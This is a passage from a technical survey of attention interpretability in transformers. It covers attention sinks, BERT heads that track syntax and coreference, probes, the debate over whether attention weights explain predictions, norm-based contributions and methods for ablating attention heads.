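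In another experiment, Sun and colleagues left the first 1,024 positions of each text out of the training objective, so the model was never trained to predict from a short context. The share of heads with sinks fell to 13% or less. They conclude that sinks mainly help a head ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. This result is compatible with Barbero and colleagues' length experiments, because their longer texts still included short contexts at the beginning. However, the results with gates contradict the claim that long texts require sinks.

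Papers disagree somewhat about whether sinks carry information. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that a sink's value vector varies much less than those of other tokens, so it can carry little information about the particular text. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that sinks encode global information that affects the output. The no-op account is better supported for text models, but someone studying an image-and-text model should test it on that model before relying on it.

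Developers have begun to build remedies for attention sinks into their models. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no sinks in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next as a released model with gates. GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash instead use a learned bias that absorbs surplus attention. Gates make an attention map less cluttered, but their effect is one more thing the map doesn't show. If a gate has shut off a head's output, the head's weights still add up to 1 and may be concentrated on one word, even though almost nothing from that word gets through.

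## What BERT's attention heads have been found to track

To measure how reliably attention heads follow grammatical relations, which a drawing of one sentence cannot show, Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on Wall Street Journal articles in which linguists had annotated the structure of every sentence. They then compared each head's attention weights with those annotations.

A *dependency parse* links each word in a sentence, except the main one, to a parent word. In "The dog chased the ball", the parent of "ball" is "chased", and the link is labeled "direct object". The parent of each "the" is the noun that follows it. Linguists call the parent the "head" of the relation, which is unrelated to attention heads.

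### Scoring a head as a parser

Clark and colleagues treated every attention head as a simple parser that needs no training. For each word, the head's prediction is the other word with the largest attention weight, excluding [CLS] and [SEP]. If a head's attention from "ball" is 0.7 on [SEP], 0.2 on "chased" and 0.1 on the rest, its prediction is "chased", which counts as correct even though most of the weight is on [SEP]. They scored each of the 144 heads in both directions, from a word to its parent and from the parent to the word, which gave 288 candidates for each relation.

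Some relations are easy to guess from English word order, so for each relation the baseline always picks the word at whichever fixed distance works best. For direct objects, this is the second word to the left. In "chased the ball", for example, the baseline starts at "ball" and picks "chased".

| Relation | Best head (layer-number) | Accuracy | Fixed-offset baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle ("gave *up*") | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% |
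| Determiner ("*the* ball") | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun ("*stock* market") | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The heads for determiners, direct objects and objects of prepositions beat the baseline by more than 40 percentage points. The head for verb particles has the highest accuracy but is much weaker evidence, since always picking the previous word is right 91.4% of the time. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head is no better than always picking the next word.

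No single head does well on syntax as a whole, because each of the good heads tracks only particular relations. A general-purpose head's query and key matrices would have to match objects with verbs, determiners with nouns, and so on for dozens of relations.

The heads also don't always follow linguists' annotation conventions, which BERT wasn't trained on. In possessives, head 7-6 links the *'s* to the thing possessed, while the annotation links the noun before the *'s* to it. Clark and colleagues counted the head's link as correct, so its 80.5% accuracy on possessives partly reflects this change in scoring.

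### Coreference

Two expressions, such as "Mary" and "she", are *coreferent* if they refer to the same thing. Coreferent expressions are usually farther apart than grammatically linked words, so position is less helpful for finding them. For each expression that referred back to something, Clark and colleagues checked whether a head's largest weight fell on an earlier mention of the same thing.

Head 5-4 picked the correct antecedent for a mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A rule-based program that also checked number, gender and person reached 69%. The head did relatively well on common nouns, scoring 58% against 40% for matching the main word, perhaps because it can link synonyms.

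These texts were at most 128 tokens long, so they excluded the longest coreference links. A neural system built for the task scored 83% on full documents, so head 5-4 detects coreference fairly well, though incompletely.

### Combining the heads

If each head covers a few relations, the heads together may cover much more. Clark and colleagues tested this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from the inside of a network while the network stays fixed. Their probe computes the probability that word i is the parent of word j:

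p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σₖ (wₖ · αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ · αᵏⱼᵢ))

Here αᵏᵢⱼ is the attention weight from word i to word j in head k, and αᵏⱼᵢ is the weight in the other direction. The probe learns only wₖ and uₖ, two numbers for each of the 144 heads, which set how much it relies on that head. The probe found the right parent for 61% of words.

A larger version of the probe weights each head according to the two words, which it represents with GloVe vectors, lists of numbers that don't vary with context. For "the" and "cat", it can give more weight to head 8-11. This version scored 77%, while a small network that used the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention, scored 58%. The larger probe scored only 30% when it used attention from a BERT with trained word and position vectors but otherwise random parameters.

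The gap between 58% and 77% is good evidence that BERT's attention maps contain information about syntax beyond what the words and the distances between them provide. But the probe learned from parsed sentences which heads to weight most for which words, so its score does not show that BERT itself combines the heads this way.

### Rebuilding whole trees

Several researchers have tried to extract complete parse trees from attention without training a probe. The usual method treats one head's attention weights as the strengths of possible links between words and computes the *maximum spanning tree*, the tree that connects all the words with the greatest total weight.

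Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, applied this method to BERT-large and to RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. The best trees were only slightly better than linking every word to its neighbour, although the method was given the correct main word of each sentence and the baseline was not.

When Htut and colleagues scored links one at a time, as in the earlier study, they found the same specialized heads on a different set of parsed sentences. BERT-large's best head for direct objects was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 40.5% for always choosing the word at a fixed offset. For adjectives, the figures were 84.0% and 78.7%. RoBERTa did worse than BERT on these individual links but better on the main relations within the spanning trees, so how well it appeared to capture syntax depended on the extraction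 method.

*Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) gives a reason why the trees are poor. The method assumes that a head's weights are higher between grammatically linked words than between any others, but a high weight may instead reflect coreference or similar meanings. Because the algorithm must still put every word in the tree, a specialized head's weights for words outside its specialty add false links.

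### Semantic roles and fine-tuning

Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that track meaning instead of grammar. They used FrameNet, a database of sentences in which annotators have marked the roles in a situation, such as the buyer, seller and goods in a sale. They kept only sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart, to rule out simple attention to neighbours, and dropped sentences of more than 12 tokens, which are more likely to describe several situations. This left 473 sentences.

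Each head's score was the largest weight it put on any marked link in a sentence, averaged over the sentences. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with scores of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both heads put a high weight on "he" when updating "agitated".

Kovaleva and colleagues call this limited evidence, and it may be weaker than it looks. They note that both heads were above the 99th percentile of all heads, but with 144 heads, one or two will always be near that mark, whatever the measure. They also had no positional baseline. Their search for heads that link verbs to subjects or pronouns to nouns found only heads that mostly attend to neighbouring words, and in English these relations often hold between neighbours.

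Fine-tuning changed attention less than one might expect, with the largest changes in the last two layers on six of seven language tasks. Some heads put more weight on nouns, direct objects or negations, but these weights stayed very small. Guan and colleagues likewise found that many heads in BERT-large kept the same type of attention pattern after fine-tuning, with some changes in the highest layers.

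Htut and colleagues saw little change after training BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another raised the best head's accuracy on subjects that are whole clauses, from 48.1% to 63.0%. However, all the published percentages for this relation are consistent with a sample of only 27, which would make the gain four cases.

### Layers and kinds of knowledge

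Rogers and colleagues found wide agreement in 2020 that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. Consistent with this, the best specialized heads that Clark and colleagues list, including the coreference head, are all in layers 4 to 9 of 12. The lower layers have the most information about word order, and the final layers are the most specific to the training task. Researchers disagreed about simpler properties such as parts of speech, which some found mainly in early layers and others in the middle. One view was that information about meaning is spread across the whole network.

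The survey also describes large gaps in what BERT had learned. BERT had some knowledge of who plays which role, since it rated "to tip a chef" as more likely than "to tip a robin" but less likely than "to tip a waiter". It could fill in many facts about the world but did not combine them well. It predicted that people can walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people. It also represented numbers poorly, and replacing the names in a coreference task changed 85% of its predictions. A head that links mentions correctly in newspaper text may therefore not reflect a general ability to identify which mentions refer to the same entity.

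Rogers and colleagues concluded that attention weights do not directly encode syntactic structure, mainly because nobody had extracted full parse trees from them. The attention probe's 77% score is compatible with this conclusion, because the probe required parsed sentences to learn how to combine the heads. They also report that some of BERT's predictions stayed the same when researchers shuffled the words. This could mean that BERT's knowledge of syntax was incomplete, but they thought it more likely that its tasks didn't require that knowledge.

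### Probes of hidden states

Much of BERTology does not use attention weights at all. It trains probes on *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent each token between layers. In the structural probe that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, a learned matrix B turns the difference between two words' hidden states into a squared distance:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B until this distance is close to the number of links between the two words in the parse. "Dog" and "ball" in the example sentence are two links apart, through "chased". Connecting all the words with the smallest total distance then gives a tree that contains about 80% of the correct links, ignoring their direction. Clark and colleagues suggest that hidden states therefore contain little more syntax than attention maps, although the two probes' scores are not directly comparable.

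Probes can detect information that no single head displays, but a probe may learn part of the answer during its training. Rogers and colleagues ask how much a probe's result tells us about BERT if a more complex probe would recover more information. Different probes can also lead to contradictory conclusions. Some researchers have therefore removed one kind of information from the hidden states and checked whether BERT's predictions get worse. They found that BERT relies on parts of speech when it predicts words.

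### How much the choice of head inflates the score

Picking the head with the highest accuracy also risks picking one that fits by accident. If 288 independent candidates were each right half the time, the best would score about 55% on 1,000 examples by chance, and over 75% on 27 examples.

The fixed-offset baseline benefits less from luck because there are few plausible offsets to choose from, so small leads such as 70.4% against 70.2% are not meaningful.

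Luck cannot explain the strongest results. Htut and colleagues also picked the best head from a BERT-large with random weights, which has the same 384 heads to choose from. It was right on 12.9% of direct objects, compared with 86.4% for the trained model. The random model's best score on any relation was 22.2%, for clausal subjects, which had few cases.

A fixed offset is still a weak baseline. Determiners nearly always precede their noun, so a rule such as "pick the next noun" would probably score much higher than the offset's 51.7%. Head 8-11 may follow such a rule instead of tracking the determiner relation itself. Testing this would require sentences where the two give different answers, such as those containing "the stock market", where the next noun is "stock" but the determiner's parent is "market".

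### The same unit on different text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a pattern can also depend on the text a researcher uses. They studied single neurons, meaning single numbers in the final hidden state of [CLS], and listed the ten sentences that produced the highest values for each.

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meanings of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described historical events, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets. The three lists had nothing obvious in common, though each looked like clear evidence of what the neuron detected. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

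Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 82% of those for random combinations of neurons, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be alike. Each dataset also occupies its own region, with different sentences at its edge.

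They did not test attention heads. The results for syntactic heads are less exposed to this illusion because researchers chose the relation in advance and scored every example of it, not just the ten most striking ones. Researchers also found the same result for direct objects in a different model and on different sentences. A description based on browsing a head's strongest weights in one corpus lacks both of these safeguards.

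Finding a reliable attention pattern does not show that BERT uses it for a given task. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled either of the two semantic heads they had identified, accuracy did not fall on any of the seven tasks. Clark and colleagues accept this limit. They wanted to find out what BERT had learned, and they count a head that tracks a relation as a finding even if some tasks don't need that head.

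### Newer encoders and generative models

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Among studies that compared layers, the most common finding was that syntactic information is strongest in the middle layers, which supports the 2020 consensus. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered the information they were looking for, as did 79% of 140 studies of internal mechanisms.

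These rates are probably too high, because positive results are easier to publish. Probes succeeded about equally often on all kinds of syntax, although the models performed clearly better on some kinds than on others. Graichen and colleagues take this as a further sign that a probe's success does not measure how well a model uses the information. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and 69% of the articles cover only English. Only 19% of the studies intervened in a model to test cause and effect.

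*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disagrees about the layers, finding few units in the middle layers that responded to syntax. Agreement, such as between subject and verb, mainly involved units in the feed-forward layers. Attention units were more important for relations that often span longer distances, such as between a reflexive pronoun and its antecedent. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. A hidden state accumulates the output of all the layers before it, so syntax may be easiest to detect with a probe some way above the units that computed it. If feed-forward layers handle agreement, a study of attention weights alone will miss much of it.

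Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, applied the structural probe to BERT and four other models, including the newer encoder ModernBERT and the generative model GPT-J. They scored 42 relations separately. As with single attention heads, the probe recovered objects better than subjects. In BERT, the distance between the linked words (its average and spread) and the diversity of the parent words together explained about 74% of the variation in scores across relations. Relations with more varied parents were harder to recover, and the pattern was similar in all five models.

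Vigneaux and colleagues connect this to the earlier finding that syntactic heads mostly point from a word to its parent. If the possible parents have very different vectors, one query may not match them all. This conjecture would explain why BERT has a good head for determiners, whose parents are nouns, but none for syntax in general. It also suggests that the models represent a relation partly through the particular words that occur in it, and less as an abstract rule.

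Specialised heads also occur in generative language models. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) reviews a wide range of heads that track relations such as subject, object and adverb. In *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), individual heads in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse strongly influenced which sentence structure appeared in translations. In mGPT, an older model, this influence was spread more widely through the network.

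For coreference, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families on sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where the next word could be "them". They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output for "Mary and her bike" and recorded how far the probability of "them" fell. They then looked at the attention patterns of the heads that mattered, whereas the BERT studies started with attention patterns.

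One group of these heads links "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary", much as head 5-4 does in BERT. Other heads pick out the people who form a group, or attend to the people the next pronoun will refer to. Dang and colleagues selected the heads by their effect, so they have evidence that the models use these heads, which the BERT studies lacked. But their sentences follow a few fixed templates, so the same heads may behave differently in ordinary text.

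*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models and found that a model's choice of pronoun can have several competing sources. In one of the paper's texts, a technician is called "they", a customer is then called "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. Reusing the technician's earlier pronoun gives "they", repeating the most recent pronoun gives "she", and following a stereotype about technicians gives "he".

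Trinley and colleagues swapped parts of the hidden states between texts and found that all three influences were active at once. A combination of them predicted between 91% and 99.5% of the models' choices, and none was enough alone. The remembered pronoun and the stereotype acted through the same few heads, while repetition of the latest pronoun was spread over many. Heads that seem to resolve a pronoun correctly may therefore also carry the stereotype, and researchers can't tell the two apart in a sentence where both lead to the same word.

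## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Many papers before 2019 presented attention maps as explanations of a model's predictions. If a model called a film review negative and put most of its attention weight on "waste", the word was taken to be the reason for the answer. The grammatical patterns in BERT's heads don't show whether this assumption is correct, because a head can track a relation reliably without affecting the answer. Three papers from 2019 tested the assumption directly and disagreed about how far it holds.

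### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Its main model, a bidirectional LSTM, reads in both directions and produces a hidden state for every word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a classifier predicts from the weighted average.

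They trained this model on seven two-way classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes. They also trained it on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, holding the attention weights fixed. They also deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed.

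Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of word pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between attention and gradients, τ averaged 0.37 on long film reviews, so about 68% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Across all the tasks, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for word deletion.

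When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the averages for gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The LSTM therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement. Its hidden state at "waste" contains information from the rest of the review, so a weight on that state applies to more than the word itself.

Low agreement with other importance measures counts against attention only if those measures are right. Chaszczewicz cites a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of importance measures and therefore argued that agreement is not a proper test. Jain and Wallace accept that gradients are not the ground truth, but point out that on every task but one, gradients and word deletion agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

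### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. First they shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering.

In one negative review, the model's attention was on "waste" and its output was 0.01, where 0 means negative. The search found weights that put the attention on "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace measured the difference between the old weights and the ones the search found with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts, the divergence was close to 0.69.

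An attention map can make one word look decisive even when the weights barely affect the prediction. The classifier computes a score, Σᵢ αᵢ·sᵢ, and then converts it to a probability. Here αᵢ is the attention weight on hidden state i, and sᵢ is the score that state would get on its own. Suppose the LSTM has mixed information from all of a three-word text into each hidden state, so that the three scores are −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Whatever the weights, the total score lies between −4.7 and −4.5, and the probability is between 0.009 and 0.011.

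Notes about patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed these predictions a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes are strong evidence for the diagnosis, so the model has to attend to them.

### Zeroing out weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention identifies the hidden states that matter to the classifier, without asking how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the rest so that the total stayed at 1, and reran the last layer. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

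Erasing the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights help explain predictions. But in the main model tested, whose final attention layer weights sentences, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

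Serrano and Smith then erased weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models that computed attention over single words, the class often changed only after most of the weights were erased, including hundreds too small to notice on a heatmap.

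In models without any mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which matches Jain and Wallace's result with the simple layer. Multiplying each weight by its gradient often worked slightly better than using the gradient alone. This makes sense because the product estimates how much the output would change if the weight went to zero.

### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with other importance measures but not their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without using the part of the network that computes them, so no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an attention map can be one of several explanations, so finding a second doesn't make the first false.

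They proposed four tests of their own, using the same kind of LSTM on six of the classification tasks. The first was to train it with equal weights on all words, which lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on two news tasks. They dropped both tasks, reasoning that attention can't explain a model that doesn't need it. The table shows F1 scores for the other four, along with results from the third test.

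| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
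| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

For the second test, they trained eight copies of the LSTM that differed only in their random starting values. On film sentences, the copies had similar attention weights. On notes about patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between copies, so the extreme alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less surprising.

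The third test froze the LSTM's attention weights inside a simple model that processes each word separately. On all four tasks, the simple model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary and contain some measure of each word's importance. This does not show that the LSTM relied on the words it weighted most heavily. The LSTM computes its weights after reading the whole text, so they could encode its prediction, for example by being higher on positive words whenever it classifies the review as positive.

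The fourth test met their own objection by training a complete second model, the adversary. For each text, its training minimised

(difference in prediction) − λ · (difference in attention)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The adversaries matched the original F1 scores with average divergences in attention of 0.41 to 0.51. On film reviews, one reached 0.615 and still had an F1 score of 0.905. On diabetes, pushing the divergence to 0.646 lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.690. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave an adversary's weights to the simple model, it did much worse than with the LSTM's on every task except anaemia.

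Models can differ in attention and still make nearly the same predictions, although their attention differs less than the search on single texts suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should make people hesitate to look for the one true explanation in an attention map. Developers can even train a model to put little attention weight on words it demonstrably relies on.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace part of the dispute to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace's search relies on the assumption that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. The adversarial training relies on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. This second assumption seems doubtful for large networks. If it is false, the original and adversarial models may reach the same answers through different reasoning, and each attention map could be accurate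 for its own model.

### How far the results apply to BERT

Most of these experiments used recurrent networks with one attention layer, whose output goes almost directly to the classifier. In BERT-base, each head is one of 144 and works alongside residual connections, so its weights affect the prediction much less directly. Serrano and Smith warn that models with several heads may behave differently.

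The task also matters, because a classifier that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains predictions. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite a finding by Vashishth and colleagues that random attention weights hardly affect text classification, while equal weights make a translation model substantially worse.

The percentages from 2019 therefore don't apply to BERT, but the main cause of the poor match between attention and other measures probably does. The match was good when each hidden state represented one word, and poor when the network had already mixed information across words, as BERT does in every layer.

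### Why a weight is not a contribution

Even within a single attention step, a large weight can have a small effect if the token's value vector is short. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. The second contribution is more than twice as long, but an attention map would show the first token nine times as strongly.

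Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of a head for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the output projection. They proposed measuring each token's contribution by the length (or *norm*) of αᵢⱼ·f(xⱼ) instead of by αᵢⱼ alone. This *norm-based analysis* needs no gradients and no extra training.

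They applied it to BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The length of f(x) varied within a head by an average of 22% of its mean, so weights and contributions differ noticeably even for typical tokens. The difference was much larger for [SEP], which tends to have short vectors where it gets high weights. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. [SEP] contributed little despite its large share of attention, which supports the view that attention to [SEP] is a way of doing nothing.

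BERT also shortens the vectors of common words. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and the length of its vector, but only 0.06 between its rank and its attention weight. A plot of raw attention weights therefore probably overstates how much words like "the" and "of" contribute.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested weights and contributions against German and English word pairs that people had matched. They trained a transformer to translate German into English, then matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Two programs built for matching words had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Earlier researchers had concluded that attention in such models gives only noisy matches,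 but part of that noise evidently came from ignoring the vectors that the weights multiply.

The norm is still an incomplete measure of importance. It does not account for direction, so it can be large for two contributions that cancel each other out, or for one whose direction has little effect on later layers. It measures how much a token adds to one attention step, but not how much that step affects the prediction.

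### Attention or input saliency

Bastings and Filippova argue that much of the debate was about the wrong tool. Researchers who use attention as an explanation mostly want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied reader is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods, such as computing gradients or deleting words, are designed for that purpose and usually cover the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one point in it. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

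Convenience is a weak argument for attention, since gradients need only one line of code and little computation. But a plain gradient, like a plain attention weight, doesn't reflect the size of the input. If b = k·a, the gradient of b with respect to a is k, whatever the size of a. Bastings and Filippova therefore distinguish *sensitivity*, which the gradient measures, from *saliency*, which requires multiplying the gradient by the input or using a method such as integrated gradients.

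Saliency methods may not be reliable in general. Deleting words to test their importance produces text unlike the training data, and scores for single words can't show how words combine. In "not good", for example, neither word alone explains a negative verdict.

Bastings and Filippova also accept that studying the role of attention inside a model is a legitimate goal, which is the best defence of the work on BERT's heads. A researcher who asks whether a head links objects to verbs needs to know where that head gets its information. Attention weights show this, and norms improve on them, but the gradient of the final score with respect to each word doesn't show it. It is still a mistake to treat the weights or norms as a list of the words that led to the prediction.

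### Tests on transformers since 2025

Recent comparisons on transformers are more favourable to attention than the 2019 debate suggests, though not consistently. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They averaged attention over all layers and heads and kept only the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. Their win rate is how often these tokens preserved the prediction better than the same number of randomly chosen tokens, so 50% is chance.

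On short film-review sentences, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in all seven models, but its win rates ranged only from 45% to 68% and were below 55% in three models. Gradients were easy to beat here because they often picked function words at the start of the sentence and did worse than chance in five of the seven models.

The result also depended on the test. With Llama 3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate was 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but 42.6% when they replaced those tokens with ones from other texts. The gradient's win rate stayed at about 83%. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, changing the test moved attention's win rate across 55%, their threshold for positive evidence. Small changes in the prompt's wording also mattered. For GPT-2 on the film sentences, attention beat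 gradients by 10.7 percentage points with one prompt and lost by 11.8 with another.

They also tested BERT-base on five datasets. On long film reviews, the tokens chosen by attention did significantly better than random ones in 33.2% of examples, compared with 57.4% for gradients. On the other four datasets, neither method did significantly better than random in any example. Such differences may be hard to detect in short texts, but the results give little support for reading averaged BERT attention as an explanation. A well-chosen single head might do better. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) also ranks raw attention below its own method, which uses the network's internal activations, on BERT, two of its relatives and Llama 2.

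Attention did much better in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026). This study fed importance maps from one translation model into the attention of a second, smaller model that was learning to imitate it. Attention maps and value-zeroing maps helped the second model most, followed by maps from gradient methods. Value zeroing blanks out one token's value vector at a time and measures the effect on the other tokens. The set-up resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's use of frozen weights and has the same weakness, since it measures how useful a map is to another model. It may also favour maps that came from an attention layer.

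Models with similar attention can make predictions for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one to explain the closed model's answers. Average attention was very similar across models, with squared correlations of 0.747 to 0.984, but the models were much less similar in which parts of the input changed the prediction when removed. If two models have nearly the same attention map but depend on different words, the map can't accurately show what both depend on.

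In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) multiplied the attention scores in small language models by up to 16 before the softmax, which puts most of the weight on one token. The models still produced usable text, although their prediction error rose by 16% to 27%. In these models, the exact attention weights seem to matter less than which token gets the most weight.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, shifted the attention of four language models towards articles, prepositions and punctuation. They had evidence that such tokens help models keep track of context. The change raised attention to nearby tokens of this type by 16% to 24%, but GPT-2 and a small Llama model did no better. A larger Llama model did worse in two runs, and OPT-1.3B gained slightly at short distances and lost slightly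 at longer ones. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes the computation without driving it. They checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens. They also changed every head in the same way, so particular heads could still matter.

Their second argument is weaker. They report that how quickly a model's attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves a fact from earlier in the text. But OPT, whose attention fades more slowly than the small Llama model's, retrieved facts from 80 tokens back more often (84.0% vs. 58.5%), as one would expect from their attention weights. Both models retrieved distant facts more often than near ones, although their average attention to distant tokens was much lower, which is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Even this evidence is uncertain, because the test also spaced the more distant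 facts differently.

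## Removing attention heads to test what they do

Attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. Researchers test this with *ablation*, which means changing the head's output and measuring how the model's answers change. If the answers hardly change, the model can do without that head on that task, however clear its attention pattern looks.

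### What to put in the head's place

Later layers need input from each head, so researchers who remove a head have to replace its output with something, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a head outputs 10 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 12 when it is plural, and the next layer subtracts 11 before using the number. That layer normally works with −1 and 1. Replacing the head's output with zero gives the layer −11, which is far below the usual value for a singular subject and never occurs in normal use. Replacing it with the average, 11, gives the layer 0, which doesn't indicate singular or plural. Replacing it with the output from a sentence of the opposite kind gives the layer a value it normally receives, but for the wrong kind of subject.

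| Replacement | What the test removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the head adds | May be far from any normal output |
| Average over a set of inputs | Information that varies within the set | Depends on the set |
| Output on another input | Information that differs between the two inputs | Adds the other input's information |
| Output with uniform attention weights | The learned attention pattern | The head still passes on an average of all tokens |

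*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing even an irrelevant head can disturb later components that do matter. Its method had to keep more of the network to maintain good performance when it used zeros. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends averages and outputs from other inputs because they keep the network closer to its usual values. An output from another input is probably the safest choice, since the head does produce it, although it may not fit the rest of the sentence. It also tends to have a larger effect. In the example, it moves the head's output by 2, while the average moves it by only 1, so the two tests can give different scores for the same head.

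*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a removed component's output with the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. Zero isn't always the most damaging replacement. In small image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing feature maps did less damage than replacing them with their averages, perhaps because many values in such maps are already zero.

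Giving a head uniform attention weights tests only whether the model needs that head's particular attention pattern. It can also increase the head's contribution. A head that puts nearly all its weight on [SEP] normally adds very little, but with uniform weights it adds an average over all the tokens.

### How many heads a trained model can lose

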